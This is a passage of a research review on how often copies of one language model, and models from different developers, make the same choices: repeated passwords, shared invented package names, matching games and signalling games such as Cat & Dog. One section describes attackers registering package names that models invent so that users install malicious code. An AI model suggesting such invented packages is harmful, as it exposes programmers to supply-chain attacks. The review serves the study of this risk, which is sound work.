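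Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords in 50 runs. One, beginning "G7$kL9#m", appeared 18 times, and three others appeared twice each. The coordination index is therefore (18 × 17 + 3 × 2 × 1) / (50 × 49) = 0.127, meaning two copies of Claude would have picked the same password about once in eight tries. GPT-5.2 repeated one password once, for an index of 0.0008, and Gemini 3 Flash produced no repeats.

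No two models produced the same password, so cross-agreement in the sample is zero and the whole agreement gap, about 0.04 on average, comes from Claude repeating its own passwords. With fifty runs per model, rare matches between developers remain possible, but frequent ones are very unlikely. Each model appears to have its own template, since nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords begin with "v" and none of Claude's do.

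Within a model, the templates produce many answers that almost match. Claude's answers repeatedly combine the same few characters in slightly different orders, and all 50 contain "L", "9", "m", "2", "$" and "#". They would score as highly repetitive on a measure of similarity, but a login accepts only an exact match. GPT-5.2 is an even clearer case, since it kept to a recognisable pattern but repeated itself only once. Copies with a predictable style may therefore still make different choices when the answer has many parts and each can vary a little.

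Claude still repeated passwords after the temperature was raised to 1.0, the highest setting the model allows. In ten further runs, the most common password from the original 50 appeared twice, and two of the other passwords had also appeared in that set.

### Inventing a package name

Models sometimes make unintended choices that outsiders can exploit. When a programmer asks a model for code, the answer often includes an instruction to install a package (ready-made software from a public registry), but sometimes no package of that name exists. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for programmers to install the attacker's package. If models from several companies produce the same invented name, one registration could reach users of all of them.

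In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, according to repeated checks against the Python and JavaScript registries. The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript.

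This overlap is striking because the models had no list to choose from, and a package name can be almost any short string. But it doesn't measure how often models give the same answer to the same question. A name counts as shared if every model invented it at some point in the 40,000 questions, even in answer to different ones, so asking more questions would give the models more chances to overlap. Churilov also took only one answer per question from each model, so the data can't show how often a model matches itself.

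In an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, whose questions Churilov reused, sixteen models released in 2023 and 2024 invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each invented by only one model. Those models are now old, and the proportion may have changed. Even a small minority of shared names can be enough for an attacker, who can collect thousands of answers and register only the names that recur. Two agents that have to use the same new name in a piece of code, however, need to agree on the first attempt.

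## Choices made to match an unseen partner

A model asked for a random number tends to avoid 1, 50 and 100, even though these are good choices for a player trying to match a partner. Several researchers have tested whether models still avoid such choices when told that another player is answering the same question and that both win only if their answers match. The tests also provide evidence on whether trying to match helps copies of one model more than it helps different models.

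### Copies and different models on the same questions

Ballestero and colleagues measured both self-agreement and cross-agreement on the same matching task, so their experiment gives the most direct estimate of the agreement gap. In November 2025 they gave sixteen models twelve open questions, which asked for a city, a colour, a disease and so on. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt only asked for an answer, the second promised a reward for matching another language model, and the third promised a reward for differing from it. About 300 people in the United States answered the same questions, roughly a hundred under each instruction, and the researchers compared their answers with one another.

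| Instruction | Copies | Different models | Agreement gap | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name something | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 14% |
| Match your partner | 72% | 53% | 19 points | 31% |
| Differ from your partner | 27% | 9% | 18 points | 4% |

Because the researchers paired recorded answers, only the size of the gap between copies and different models is a finding, and it is large. Different models that were trying to match did so slightly less often than copies that were not trying (53% against 58%). The reward for matching raised the match rate by about the same amount for both kinds of pair, so it barely narrowed the gap. Different models still matched far more often than people did, with or without a reward.

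Seventeen of the 120 pairs contain closely related models. Thirteen of these pair two models from the same developer, and four pair a Llama or Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained with a Llama or Qwen model from the original developer. If all seventeen had matched every time, the other 103 pairs would still have matched about 45% of the time. Unrelated models therefore match between 45% and 53% of the time on this task, unless related models match less often than unrelated ones.

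Besides rewarding matches, the matching prompt told the models to think thoroughly, which the plain prompt did not. But the prompt that rewarded different answers included the same instruction, and agreement fell, so thinking for longer does not by itself make answers converge.

Twelve of the sixteen models matched their copies more often when they tried to. A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters gained the most, rising from 37% to 74%. Three models matched less often, including Claude 4 Sonnet, which fell from 89% to 79%. It had already given almost the same answer every time without trying to match, so thinking about a partner could do little to raise its rate and could lower it.

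The prompts described the partner only as another language model. Copies that know they are copies can also coordinate by relying on each other to reason exactly as they do. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) discusses this idea for single-round games between identical models.

### Which questions have a shared answer

Agreement varies widely between questions, which the averages do not show. Ballestero and colleagues list the most frequent answers in the combined output of all sixteen models, with the share each received. For seven of the questions, the table shows how often two answers drawn at random would match, calculated from those shares. The two answers come from different models fifteen times in sixteen, so these rates are close to cross-agreement.

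| Question | Models' favourite, no partner | Models' favourite, told to match | Models match, no partner | Models match, told to match | People match, told to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturer | Toyota (92%) | Toyota (98%) | 85% | 96% | 29% |
| Flower | rose (71%) | rose (94%) | 52% | 88% | 71% |
| Positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) | 26% | 64% | 18% |
| Letter | A (27%) | E (50%) | 13–15% | 47% | 54% |
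| City | Tokyo (45%) | Paris (53%) | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| Athlete | LeBron James (68%) | LeBron James (37%) | 48% | 29% | 14% |
| Disease | diabetes (29%) | influenza (33%) | 19% | 20% | 28% |

The models do change their usual answers when asked to match a partner's number. They answered 1 only 6% of the time when the prompt mentioned no partner, but 79% of the time when it asked for a match. The human participants wrote 2 more often than 1. By the test of Bardsley and colleagues, the models' shift to 1 suggests team reasoning, in which players look for a rule that would serve them both.

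When several such rules are available, the players need to choose the same one. A player asked for a letter could pick A because it comes first in the alphabet, or E because it is the most common letter in English text. When asked to match, the models chose E half the time and A nearly all the rest of the time. Among people, 73% chose A, so they matched more often than the models did.

Prompting the models to match a partner made them match less often on athletes. LeBron James had been the clear favourite, but many models switched to Lionel Messi, whose share rose from 14% to 34%. On cities, the models switched from one favourite to another, and their match rate barely improved. They matched poorly on diseases under both prompts. Half the people who were trying to match said cancer, while the models divided their answers among influenza, diabetes, cancer, Covid-19 and Alzheimer's.

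In real use, agents also receive different instructions from different users. In a further test, Ballestero and colleagues told each run to answer as a person with the age, occupation and other traits of one of fifty human participants. This lowered agreement between different models on the matching task. Two agents may therefore fail to match partly because their users differ, whichever models they run on.

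### Choosing from a shuffled list

Aharon and colleagues used fixed lists of options, whose order provides a cue that open questions lack. In their main analysis, they shuffled the options and pooled the answers of three Llamas, two Qwens and two GPT-oss models to the 28 questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the prompt simply asked for a choice, the pooled models agreed more than people did. When it asked for a match, they did about as well as the Amsterdam participants but clearly worse than the Nottingham participants.

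Agreement rose when the researchers restricted the pool to one family. The table gives the normalised coordination index, on which random choice scores about 1.

| City and instruction | People | Llama family | Qwen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
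| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

According to the paper's appendix, people still outperform single model families in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". That claim is hard to reconcile with these figures, in which the Llama models score higher than people in every row and the Qwen models score lower only in the last, by 0.04.

The family scores include matches between sibling models as well as between copies of the same model. Pairs of answers from the same model are also more common in a family pool than in the mixed pool, so some of the improvement would have appeared even if siblings were no more alike than models from different developers. The scores still set a lower bound for copies. On average, models agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other, so copies of the Llamas must on average have matched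 at least as often as the family did, apart from sampling error.

### Where models and people part

On a few Nottingham questions, people converged on an answer that the models did not. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two options.

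Another list was Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida and scored 2.88, which with five options means a match rate of about 58%. The models tended to choose whichever place came first. Aharon and colleagues then tried a prompt that recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, and the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. With this prompt, the models scored 4.96 when asked only to pick an option and 4.75 when guessing what another model would choose, close to the maximum of 5, but only 2.86 when trying to match. Mentioning a partner can't by itself explain the drop, because the guessing prompt mentions one too.

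Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, the start of a new millennium. Some chose 1980 or 1981, perhaps because of local events. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. That reason works as well as the millennium if the partner also notices it, and another language model might.

People agreed most about prizes. Offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, they chose money and scored 4.33 when trying to match, a match rate of about 87%. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when the prompt did not ask them to match. When the prompt recommended an unusual option, they switched to "win nothing", the only option that is not a prize, and their matching score rose to 3.25.

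Such differences matter most when a model has to match a person. Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with those of the human participants. Under "coordinate", the index was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone. If models had simply learned human focal points from their training text, the index should have fallen much less.

### Order, deliberation and local culture

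The models often explained that they were choosing the first option because another language model would probably do the same. Aharon and colleagues call this rule largely uninformative, and it fails when each player sees the options in a different order. But the prompt never mentioned shuffling, and choosing the first option is about as simple a rule as two players could use if they see the same list or assume that they do.

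A result from the battle of the sexes fits this reading. In this game, both players want to match, but one prefers the opera and the other the football. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in eleven of twelve pairings of different models, the players, answering directly, settled mostly or always on the opera. It made no difference which model had which role. The opera was listed first and also paid the first player more, so the experiment doesn't show which cue the models followed. Either way, different models followed the same cue, and a fixed order or fixed roles may be enough to make them match.

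More reasoning did not consistently increase agreement on the shuffled lists. Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the higher settings sometimes lowered agreement. The larger model often wrote long, elaborate justifications and then chose the first option anyway. A longer chain of thought also gives a model more chances to make an unusual choice for a reason its partner may not share.

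A prompt about local culture helped much more. It described the model and its partner as both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and instructed the model to choose what a person from there would like. The models then chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 out of 5 on that question under "coordinate". Across all the Amsterdam questions, the Qwen family's matching score rose from 1.92 to 2.80 and the Llama family's from 2.24 to 2.59. The gains in Nottingham were smaller, at 0.17 and 0.16. In the mixed pool, models given this prompt scored level with people or higher in both cities.

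The culture prompt sometimes failed. It did not lead the models to Florida. At high reasoning effort, it led GPT-oss-120B to choose 1978 in many runs, because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. Two other prompts, which described in general terms what makes an option stand out, had little effect on the mixed pool and lowered both families' matching scores in Nottingham.

The culture prompt also raised agreement when the models were asked only to pick. The Qwen family's Amsterdam score under "pick" rose from 1.77 to 2.98, higher than its score under "coordinate" with the same prompt. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving every model the same new basis for choosing, whether or not it has a partner to match. A designer who controls all the agents can do this easily. Like Other-Play, it works for agents from different companies only if every designer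 adopts it.

### Five developers and one answer each

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller test that, unlike the two experiments above, used exactly one model from each of five companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models received 75 short prompts, from "A number between 1 and 10" to "A surprising word". They were told that other AI models were answering the same prompt and that each exact match with another model earned a point.

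GPT-5 scored 138 points, Claude and Grok 128 each, DeepSeek 127 and Gemini 123, for a total of 644. Each match gave a point to both models, so there were 322 matches. Five models form ten pairs, so the 75 prompts gave 750 chances to match. On average, models from different developers therefore matched about 43% of the time (322/750).

All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10. All five also answered "pond" to "A minor lake", which surprised the author, who did not think it a natural reply. Four of the five named Springfield as a minor town in the USA, and four gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a linguist's famous example, as an unusual phrase. The models did not all agree on easy prompts such as "An island" or "A moon", where the author had expected complete agreement.

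For the prompt "An AI model", Grok answered "Grok". A model that names itself will always match its own copies, but it will match a different model only if that model names it too. If all five models had named themselves, self-agreement on the prompt would have been 1 and cross-agreement 0. For "The funniest joke", DeepSeek and Grok both gave the same joke about two hunters, more than 400 characters long, but with slightly different text. As with the passwords, two models can give nearly the same answer and still not match.

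The 43% covers only matches between models from different developers. The post's author ran each model once per prompt, so the data don't show how often two copies of the same model, such as Grok, would have matched. If copies would also have matched about 43% of the time, the prompts were hard, but if they would have matched 80% of the time, the developers' models differ a great deal. The figure is close to the 45% to 53% for unrelated models in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, but the two can't be compared closely because the questions differ and the post counted variant spellings as different answers.

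### Shared habit or reasoning about a partner

One reader of the post objected that the models were not really coordinating but repeating common patterns from their training text without thinking about each other, and that the experiment could not distinguish this shared bias from coordination. The author replied that the models' written reasoning shows otherwise. In response to "An island", Claude wrote that it was looking for a "Schelling point answer", although the instructions never used Schelling's name. The author conceded that the test lacked a baseline in which the models answer the same prompts without being told about partners or points.

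Ballestero and colleagues ran that baseline, and the results support much of the objection. Different models matched 37% of the time when they had no reason to, about 70% of their rate when they tried. The scores from Aharon and colleagues also support it. In Nottingham, the Llama family matched mainly because its models already chose alike. Its score was 1.50 above chance under "coordinate" and 1.21 above chance under "pick". People matched mainly because they tried to. Their score was only 0.20 above chance under "pick" and rose by 0.98 under "coordinate".

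The models still took the partner into account. They changed their answers to suit the game, and on several questions they did so in the same direction. Shared habit can't explain why the number 1 rose from 6% of answers to 79%, or why agreement between different models fell from 37% to 9% when they were rewarded for differing.

Written reasoning is weaker evidence than the author's reply suggests, because describing a strategy for matching and actually matching don't always go together. Ballestero and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the models' reasoning texts by the strategy they described. The share that discussed what a partner would think of, or which answer stood out as a meeting point, was 68 percentage points higher under the matching prompt than under the plain one, but agreement between copies rose by only 14 points. GPT-4o wrote no reasoning under the matching prompt,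 but its copies' match rate rose from 54% to 74%. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote thousands of sentences, and its copies matched less often than under the plain prompt.

The two explanations also overlap, because a model has to predict another model's answer using the same associations that produce its own habits. If those associations differ between developers, careful reasoning about the partner may lead their models to different "obvious" answers, as it did with the letters A and E.

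### Similar success rates are not the same choices

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and concluded that coordination behaviour has converged. In six games classed as coordination games, the models' success rates all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, with no systematic difference between developers. Their rates of cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma varied much more, from 1.5% to 71.5%.

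The success rate is the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched, regardless of which option they matched on. If eight of sixteen models always chose the first restaurant and the other eight always chose the second, and each played once against every model, including a copy of itself, each would match eight of its sixteen partners. All sixteen would then have a success rate of exactly 0.5, with no variation between them, even though models from different groups would never match.

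The games also differ from the one-shot tasks above. Most lasted ten rounds, and the players saw the full history so far, so a model could reach a match by adapting to its partner. In matching pennies, one of the six games, one player tries to avoid a match. Two others are versions of the stag hunt, in which both players do best if they hunt the stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. A high match rate in a stag hunt may reflect a shared understanding of the payoffs and be weak evidence about arbitrary choices.

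Nine of the 25 models, including the strongest, played only against fixed strategies, such as one that always chooses the same option. The other sixteen played themselves and one another, five times per game, but Affonso doesn't give separate coordination rates for the two kinds of pairing. Anyone could calculate them from the full dataset, which is public.

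## Signalling games and written policies, with copies and with other models

In the experiments so far, both players had the same role, each naming an option and winning if the two matched. Agents that share a road or a piece of code often have different roles. One sends a signal and the other interprets it, or one goes first and the other waits. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on nine small games, most of which give the players different roles, and paired the models both with themselves and with models from other developers. Three of the games last ten rounds, which gives the players time to learn from each other, while the other six end after a single choice, exchange or crossing. Each game isolates one difficulty, which makes failures easier to interpret. The researchers regard success in such simple games as necessary but not sufficient for coordination in the real world.

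### Cat & Dog

The game they studied most closely, Cat & Dog, is the signalling game with the lamp. A wall separates the two players, Alice and Bob. On Alice's side there is a cat or a dog, chosen at random. Alice moves first and has four options:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost
- leave the light off, at no cost
- remove the wall, so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5 points
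- bail out, which ends the game with 1 point

Bob then either guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.5 points. Both players get the same score. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well as signals, but only if both players use the same one. Removing the wall is a safe fallback because it needs no convention.

Let m be the probability that Bob guesses correctly after Alice has used the light. The expected score is then:

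10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10

Removing the wall yields −5 + 10 = 5 points. Signalling therefore scores higher only if 20m − 10 is greater than 5, or m is greater than 0.75.

A convention has to be very common before strangers can rely on it. Suppose a share s of agents, more than half, use "on means cat" in both roles and the rest use "on means dog". An agent that follows the more common convention succeeds with probability s, so more than 75% of agents must use that convention for signalling to be worthwhile. If everyone signals and partners meet at random, the success rate is s² + (1 − s)², which exceeds 0.75 only when more than about 85% of agents use the same convention. Bob needs less confidence than Alice. Once she has signalled, he can either guess or bail out for 0.5 points, so guessing is the better choice if his chance of being right exceeds 52.5%.

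Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced the game in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) and trained ten agents on it separately by self-play. When they paired Alice from one training run with Bob from another, about half the pairs scored +10 and the rest scored −10. Their remedy, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random. The light then carries no information, so the agent removes the wall and scores 5 with any partner trained the same way.

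In Hanabi, agents trained by off-belief learning averaged 20.92 points when paired with themselves (self-play) and 20.85 when paired with one another (cross-play). They scored about 3 points lower in self-play than the SAD agents, which used somewhat different networks, and about 18 points higher in cross-play. Hu and colleagues then repeated the training several times, each time interpreting past moves as if the previous agent had made them, rather than as random moves. Both scores rose to about 24.

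### Text agents playing with copies

Text agents choose their moves one at a time, with some written reasoning. To test copies, Hayler and colleagues gave one run of a model the role of Alice and another run the role of Bob. In the prompts, they told the agents to expect independently produced partners and to aim for a high score with such partners. They did not mention that the partner was a copy, except in a separate test.

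Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat", so it coordinated well with itself. In one episode, it failed to coordinate with GPT-5.2, a model from another developer. Gemini, as Alice, saw a cat and turned on the light. It saw no inherent reason to prefer either convention, but reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option. It noted that a guaranteed 5 was very safe but preferred the chance of 10. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "light on = dog" to be the natural convention because a light is an active warning, and the pair lost 10 points. According to Hayler and colleagues, both models justified their reading as natural, and GPT-5.2 did not consider bailing out.

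Copies of some other models often failed to coordinate, meaning they scored zero or less. Over 100 games, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 with itself and failed in 53% of games, while GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and failed in 9%. GPT-5.2's results are consistent with Alice removing the wall in 74 games, Bob reading the light correctly in 17 and Bob misreading it in 9. If that split is right, the signal worked in 17 of 26 attempts (about 65%), too few to make signalling worthwhile. Grok's results are consistent with 97 attempts to signal, of which 44 worked.

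To find out why, the researchers put models in a fixed position and asked for a move 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral 14B turned on the light whichever animal they saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so he can be right only half the time, whether he is a copy or a different model. Qwen3-Max had a clear convention as Bob, guessing cat when the light was on and dog when it was off, but it did not follow this convention as Alice. Its copies could therefore fail regularly despite having identical habits.

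Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they bailed out if they saw only a light. More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. Claude Opus 5, a later and stronger model, removed the wall in none of its trials at low effort and in 74% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11% of trials, although the older GPT-5.2 had removed it about three-quarters of the time.

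The models may reason poorly about their partners, or they may fail to notice that no convention exists. Both would produce the same mistakes in this game, and Hayler and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

Copies can also fail when they are free to talk. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that models that solve mazes well alone do reliably worse when paired with an identical copy. The drop was especially severe in distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model.

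### Text agents from different developers

Hayler and colleagues ran only a small comparison between developers for text agents because of the cost. In their first set of Cat & Dog games, with ten games per pairing, mixed pairs scored well below the safe 5 points. They ran a second set with four models and five games per pairing. The table gives the average scores, with pairs of copies on the diagonal.

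| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Pairs of copies averaged 4.5 points and mixed pairs averaged 2.9. The difference of 1.6 has a standard error of about 1.4, so these games are too few to show that copies did better. On average, both kinds of pair would have scored more by always removing the wall.

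Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have done that, since it scored 5 as Alice in every game with every partner. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, signalled "on means cat". Two releases from the same developer can make the same arbitrary choice differently, and here the newer one is easier for an unfamiliar model to coordinate with.

### Programs written separately

Code agents, which write programs, provide much more data. Their prompt included a warning that poor coordination often comes from incompatible conventions and that a different language model might have written the partner's program. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote six programs per game.

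Hayler and colleagues paired each program with itself, with another program written by the same model, and with programs written by other models. The second kind of pairing is the true test of copies. Each pair played 100 episodes.

Each score in the table is an average over the five models, and the figure after it is the share of episodes that ended in a coordination failure. Scores in Narrow Tunnel and Brittle Bridge are negative because every step subtracts a point, and in those two a failure is a score of −20 or less.

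| Game | Program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 9.75 (0%) | 2.41 (37%) | −0.51 (51%) |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 (1%) | 7.40 (22%) | 6.48 (31%) |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 (0%) | 9.53 (3%) | 9.53 (3%) |
| Matrix Game | 1.00 (0%) | 0.93 (7%) | 0.93 (7%) |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.47 (7%) | −24.20 (20%) | −21.83 (17%) |
| Brittle Bridge | −184.61 (24%) | −86.34 (10%) | −146.85 (18%) |

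Averaged over these games, the failure rate was about 5% for a program paired with itself, 17% for two programs by the same model and 21% for programs by different models. About 70% of the extra failures therefore occur even when one model wrote both programs. A program that plays both roles can use any convention, but the same model may choose a different convention when it writes another program. In Cat & Dog, the score falls by more than 7 points from the first column to the second, and by about 3 more from the second to the third.

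The averages conceal large differences between models, as the Cat & Dog scores show.

| Model | Program with itself | Two of its own programs | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each had a stable convention. When two programs were written separately by the same one of these models, they never failed with each other. With other models' programs, GPT-5.2's failed in 63% of episodes and Gemini 3 Pro's in 57%, as expected if each developer's model has private conventions. The other three models had no stable convention, so their programs also failed with others written by the same model.

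Claude's programs seem to do worse with one another than with other models' programs, but chance probably explains much of the difference. Each model's six programs form only three separate pairs, and Claude's pairs failed in 83% of episodes. A signalling program that scores 10 with itself must use the same one of the two conventions in both roles. If a model picks "on means cat" with probability s each time it writes a program, two of its programs clash with probability 2s(1 − s), which is at most one half. Claude's failure rate would therefore probably have been lower with more pairs.

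### Matching and taking turns

The Matrix Game comes closest to plain matching. One player picks a row of an eleven-by-eleven grid, the other picks a column, and both score the number in the cell where these meet. Eleven cells hold a 1: the top two cells of the first column and nine along the diagonal. The rest hold 0 or, next to the diagonal, 0.02. Players choosing at random would land on a 1 in one of every eleven tries, on average.

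Hayler and colleagues left this game out of their main results because no strategy is clearly right for strangers. Players succeed only if they settle on the same arbitrary convention, and the researchers aim to avoid relying on such conventions. However, the game is one of the most informative for testing whether models share focal points.

Programs by different models matched 93% of the time, the same rate as two programs by one model. The individual scores are consistent with 29 of the 30 programs being compatible and one program, by DeepSeek V3.2, failing with every partner. The models' published reasoning also supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the top left corner, reasoning that picking the first option is a universal rule, while DeepSeek chose the middle of the diagonal in one of its programs.

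In Matrix Games, text agents, which choose a move in conversation, matched less reliably with copies of themselves than code agents from different developers did with each other. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 34% of its text games with itself, and GPT-5.2 failed in 22%. Hayler and colleagues still judge code agents to be worse at coordination overall.

The game Narrow Tunnel is based on a video of two Waymo cars that both hesitated at a narrow passage. Two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel and have to swap places, but only one fits in the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right gives way, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player goes first. If Claude's program controls the player heading right and GPT's controls the other, both wait. If they change ends, both try to enter at once and the rules block them. In this game, pairs of programs by the same model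 failed slightly more often than pairs by different models (20% against 17%), so the choice of who goes first varied as much within models as between them.

Brittle Bridge provides weaker evidence. Two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, with a penalty of 1,000 points. When paired with themselves, Claude's programs failed in 62% of episodes and DeepSeek's in 58%. Many failures therefore had nothing to do with an unfamiliar partner. Wolski and colleagues excluded incompetent agents from their comparison for this reason.

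### Conventions that come from the wording

Language models often break ties using the words in the description. In Cat & Dog, many programs put the two animals in alphabetical order, put the two states of the light in order, and matched first with first. "Cat" comes before "dog", so if "on" comes before "off", a lit light means cat. But other programs treated off and on as the binary digits 0 and 1, which puts "off" first and makes a lit light mean dog. The programs all matched two ordered lists, but they failed to coordinate because they ordered the light's states differently.

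Alphabetical order also reverses in German, where the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*), so the same rule gives the opposite convention.

Changing the wording also changed the text agents' behaviour, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the light's "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B bailed out more as Alice when the game was translated into German. A model's score in one version of a game therefore does not reliably predict its score in another version with the same rules.

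Labels can make coordination harder in a game that would otherwise have an obvious solution. In the Semantic Selection Game, one lever has a payoff of 1.01, slightly more than the alternatives, and another has a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably wrote programs that chose the higher-payoff lever, while all six of Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the one with the arrow. The other models switched between the two.

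In a related game, Alice learns which of four columns is active and picks a row. Bob sees the row and has to pick the active column. If they both match rows A to D with columns 1 to 4 in order, they earn 1 point each time. If they both use a less obvious mapping, they earn 1.01. They earn nothing when Alice uses one mapping and Bob the other, so players who try for the extra 0.01 risk losing the whole point.

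### A convention that different models did share

Tiny Hanabi Fixed closely resembles Cat & Dog. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player, who also holds a card, sees this move and responds. The first player can use A and C to signal the card, and there are two opposite conventions for doing so, each worth 10 points if both players follow it. B is the safe option, worth 8 points. If a misread signal scores zero, as in the researchers' example, signalling scores more on average than B only when it works more than 80% of the time.

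The rules favour neither convention, but the models independently let A stand for 1 and C for 2. Programs by different models failed in only 3% of episodes and averaged 9.53, well above the safe 8 that a strategy based on the payoffs alone, like off-belief learning, would have scored. The same kind of rule worked here but failed in Cat & Dog, probably because the order of letters and the order of numbers are more familiar than any order of lights.

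This result supports the shared-data hypothesis more directly than any other in the study, but it depends on how the agents play. As text agents, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 each failed in about 20% of games and averaged slightly less than 8.

The original version of Tiny Hanabi has different payoffs, and the only way to earn 10 every time is to play C with card 1 and A with card 2. This conflicts with the familiar order, in which A stands for 1 and B for 2. GPT-5.2 wrote a program that used the best convention, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one that used the familiar order. Different models' programs failed in 31% of episodes, ten times as often as in the version where the familiar order did not conflict with the payoffs.

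### Signals with a meaning of their own

Models from different developers do better when a hint resembles what it refers to. In Hint-Guess, each player has a hand of cards marked with a number and a letter. The first player shows one of their cards to indicate a target card in the partner's hand. A good hint may be the same card, a similar card or, if every similar card would suggest a different target, one that identifies the target by elimination. Hayler and colleagues paired Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast with one another as text agents, and the pairs won 188 of 192 games. People average about 75% in this game, but on a different selection of hands.

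Code agents did badly at the same game, because they sorted the cards and matched positions in the two lists instead of using the resemblance. Text agents occasionally made this mistake too. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the card 1C to indicate 1C, but Grok 4.1 Fast sorted both hands and took 1C, the second card in one list, to mean 2A, the second card in the other.

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, also found that different models communicated with little trouble when the signals were words. In the benchmark's game, one player gives word hints about secret keywords, and a partner has to decode them while an opponent listens in. In tests with older models, including two sizes of Llama 3.1, pairs of different models did no worse than pairs of copies. The number of misunderstandings depended mainly on how strong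 the decoding model was.

Lupu and colleagues also tested two simple programs that choose hints by word similarity. One used GloVe word embeddings, made from web pages, and the other used Word2Vec embeddings, made from news articles. The two programs played well together when each hint came from the 16 words most similar to the keyword. When hints came from more than 128 words, most of their games ended in a misunderstanding, although each program still played very well with itself. This suggests that systems built from different texts can agree on close associations but differ on remote ones. For example, "oil" is the fiftieth most similar word to "fire" in GloVe, but is not among the first thousand in Word2Vec.

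Two models may not share a convention even when it is common among people. Hayler and colleagues describe a game of simplified Hanabi in which Gemini 3 Pro hinted that two of GPT-5.2's cards were 1s. One was worth playing and the other was a useless duplicate. Many human players hint only at cards they want their partner to play, a convention that presumably appears in both models' training data. GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini was following it, played the duplicate and lost the game.

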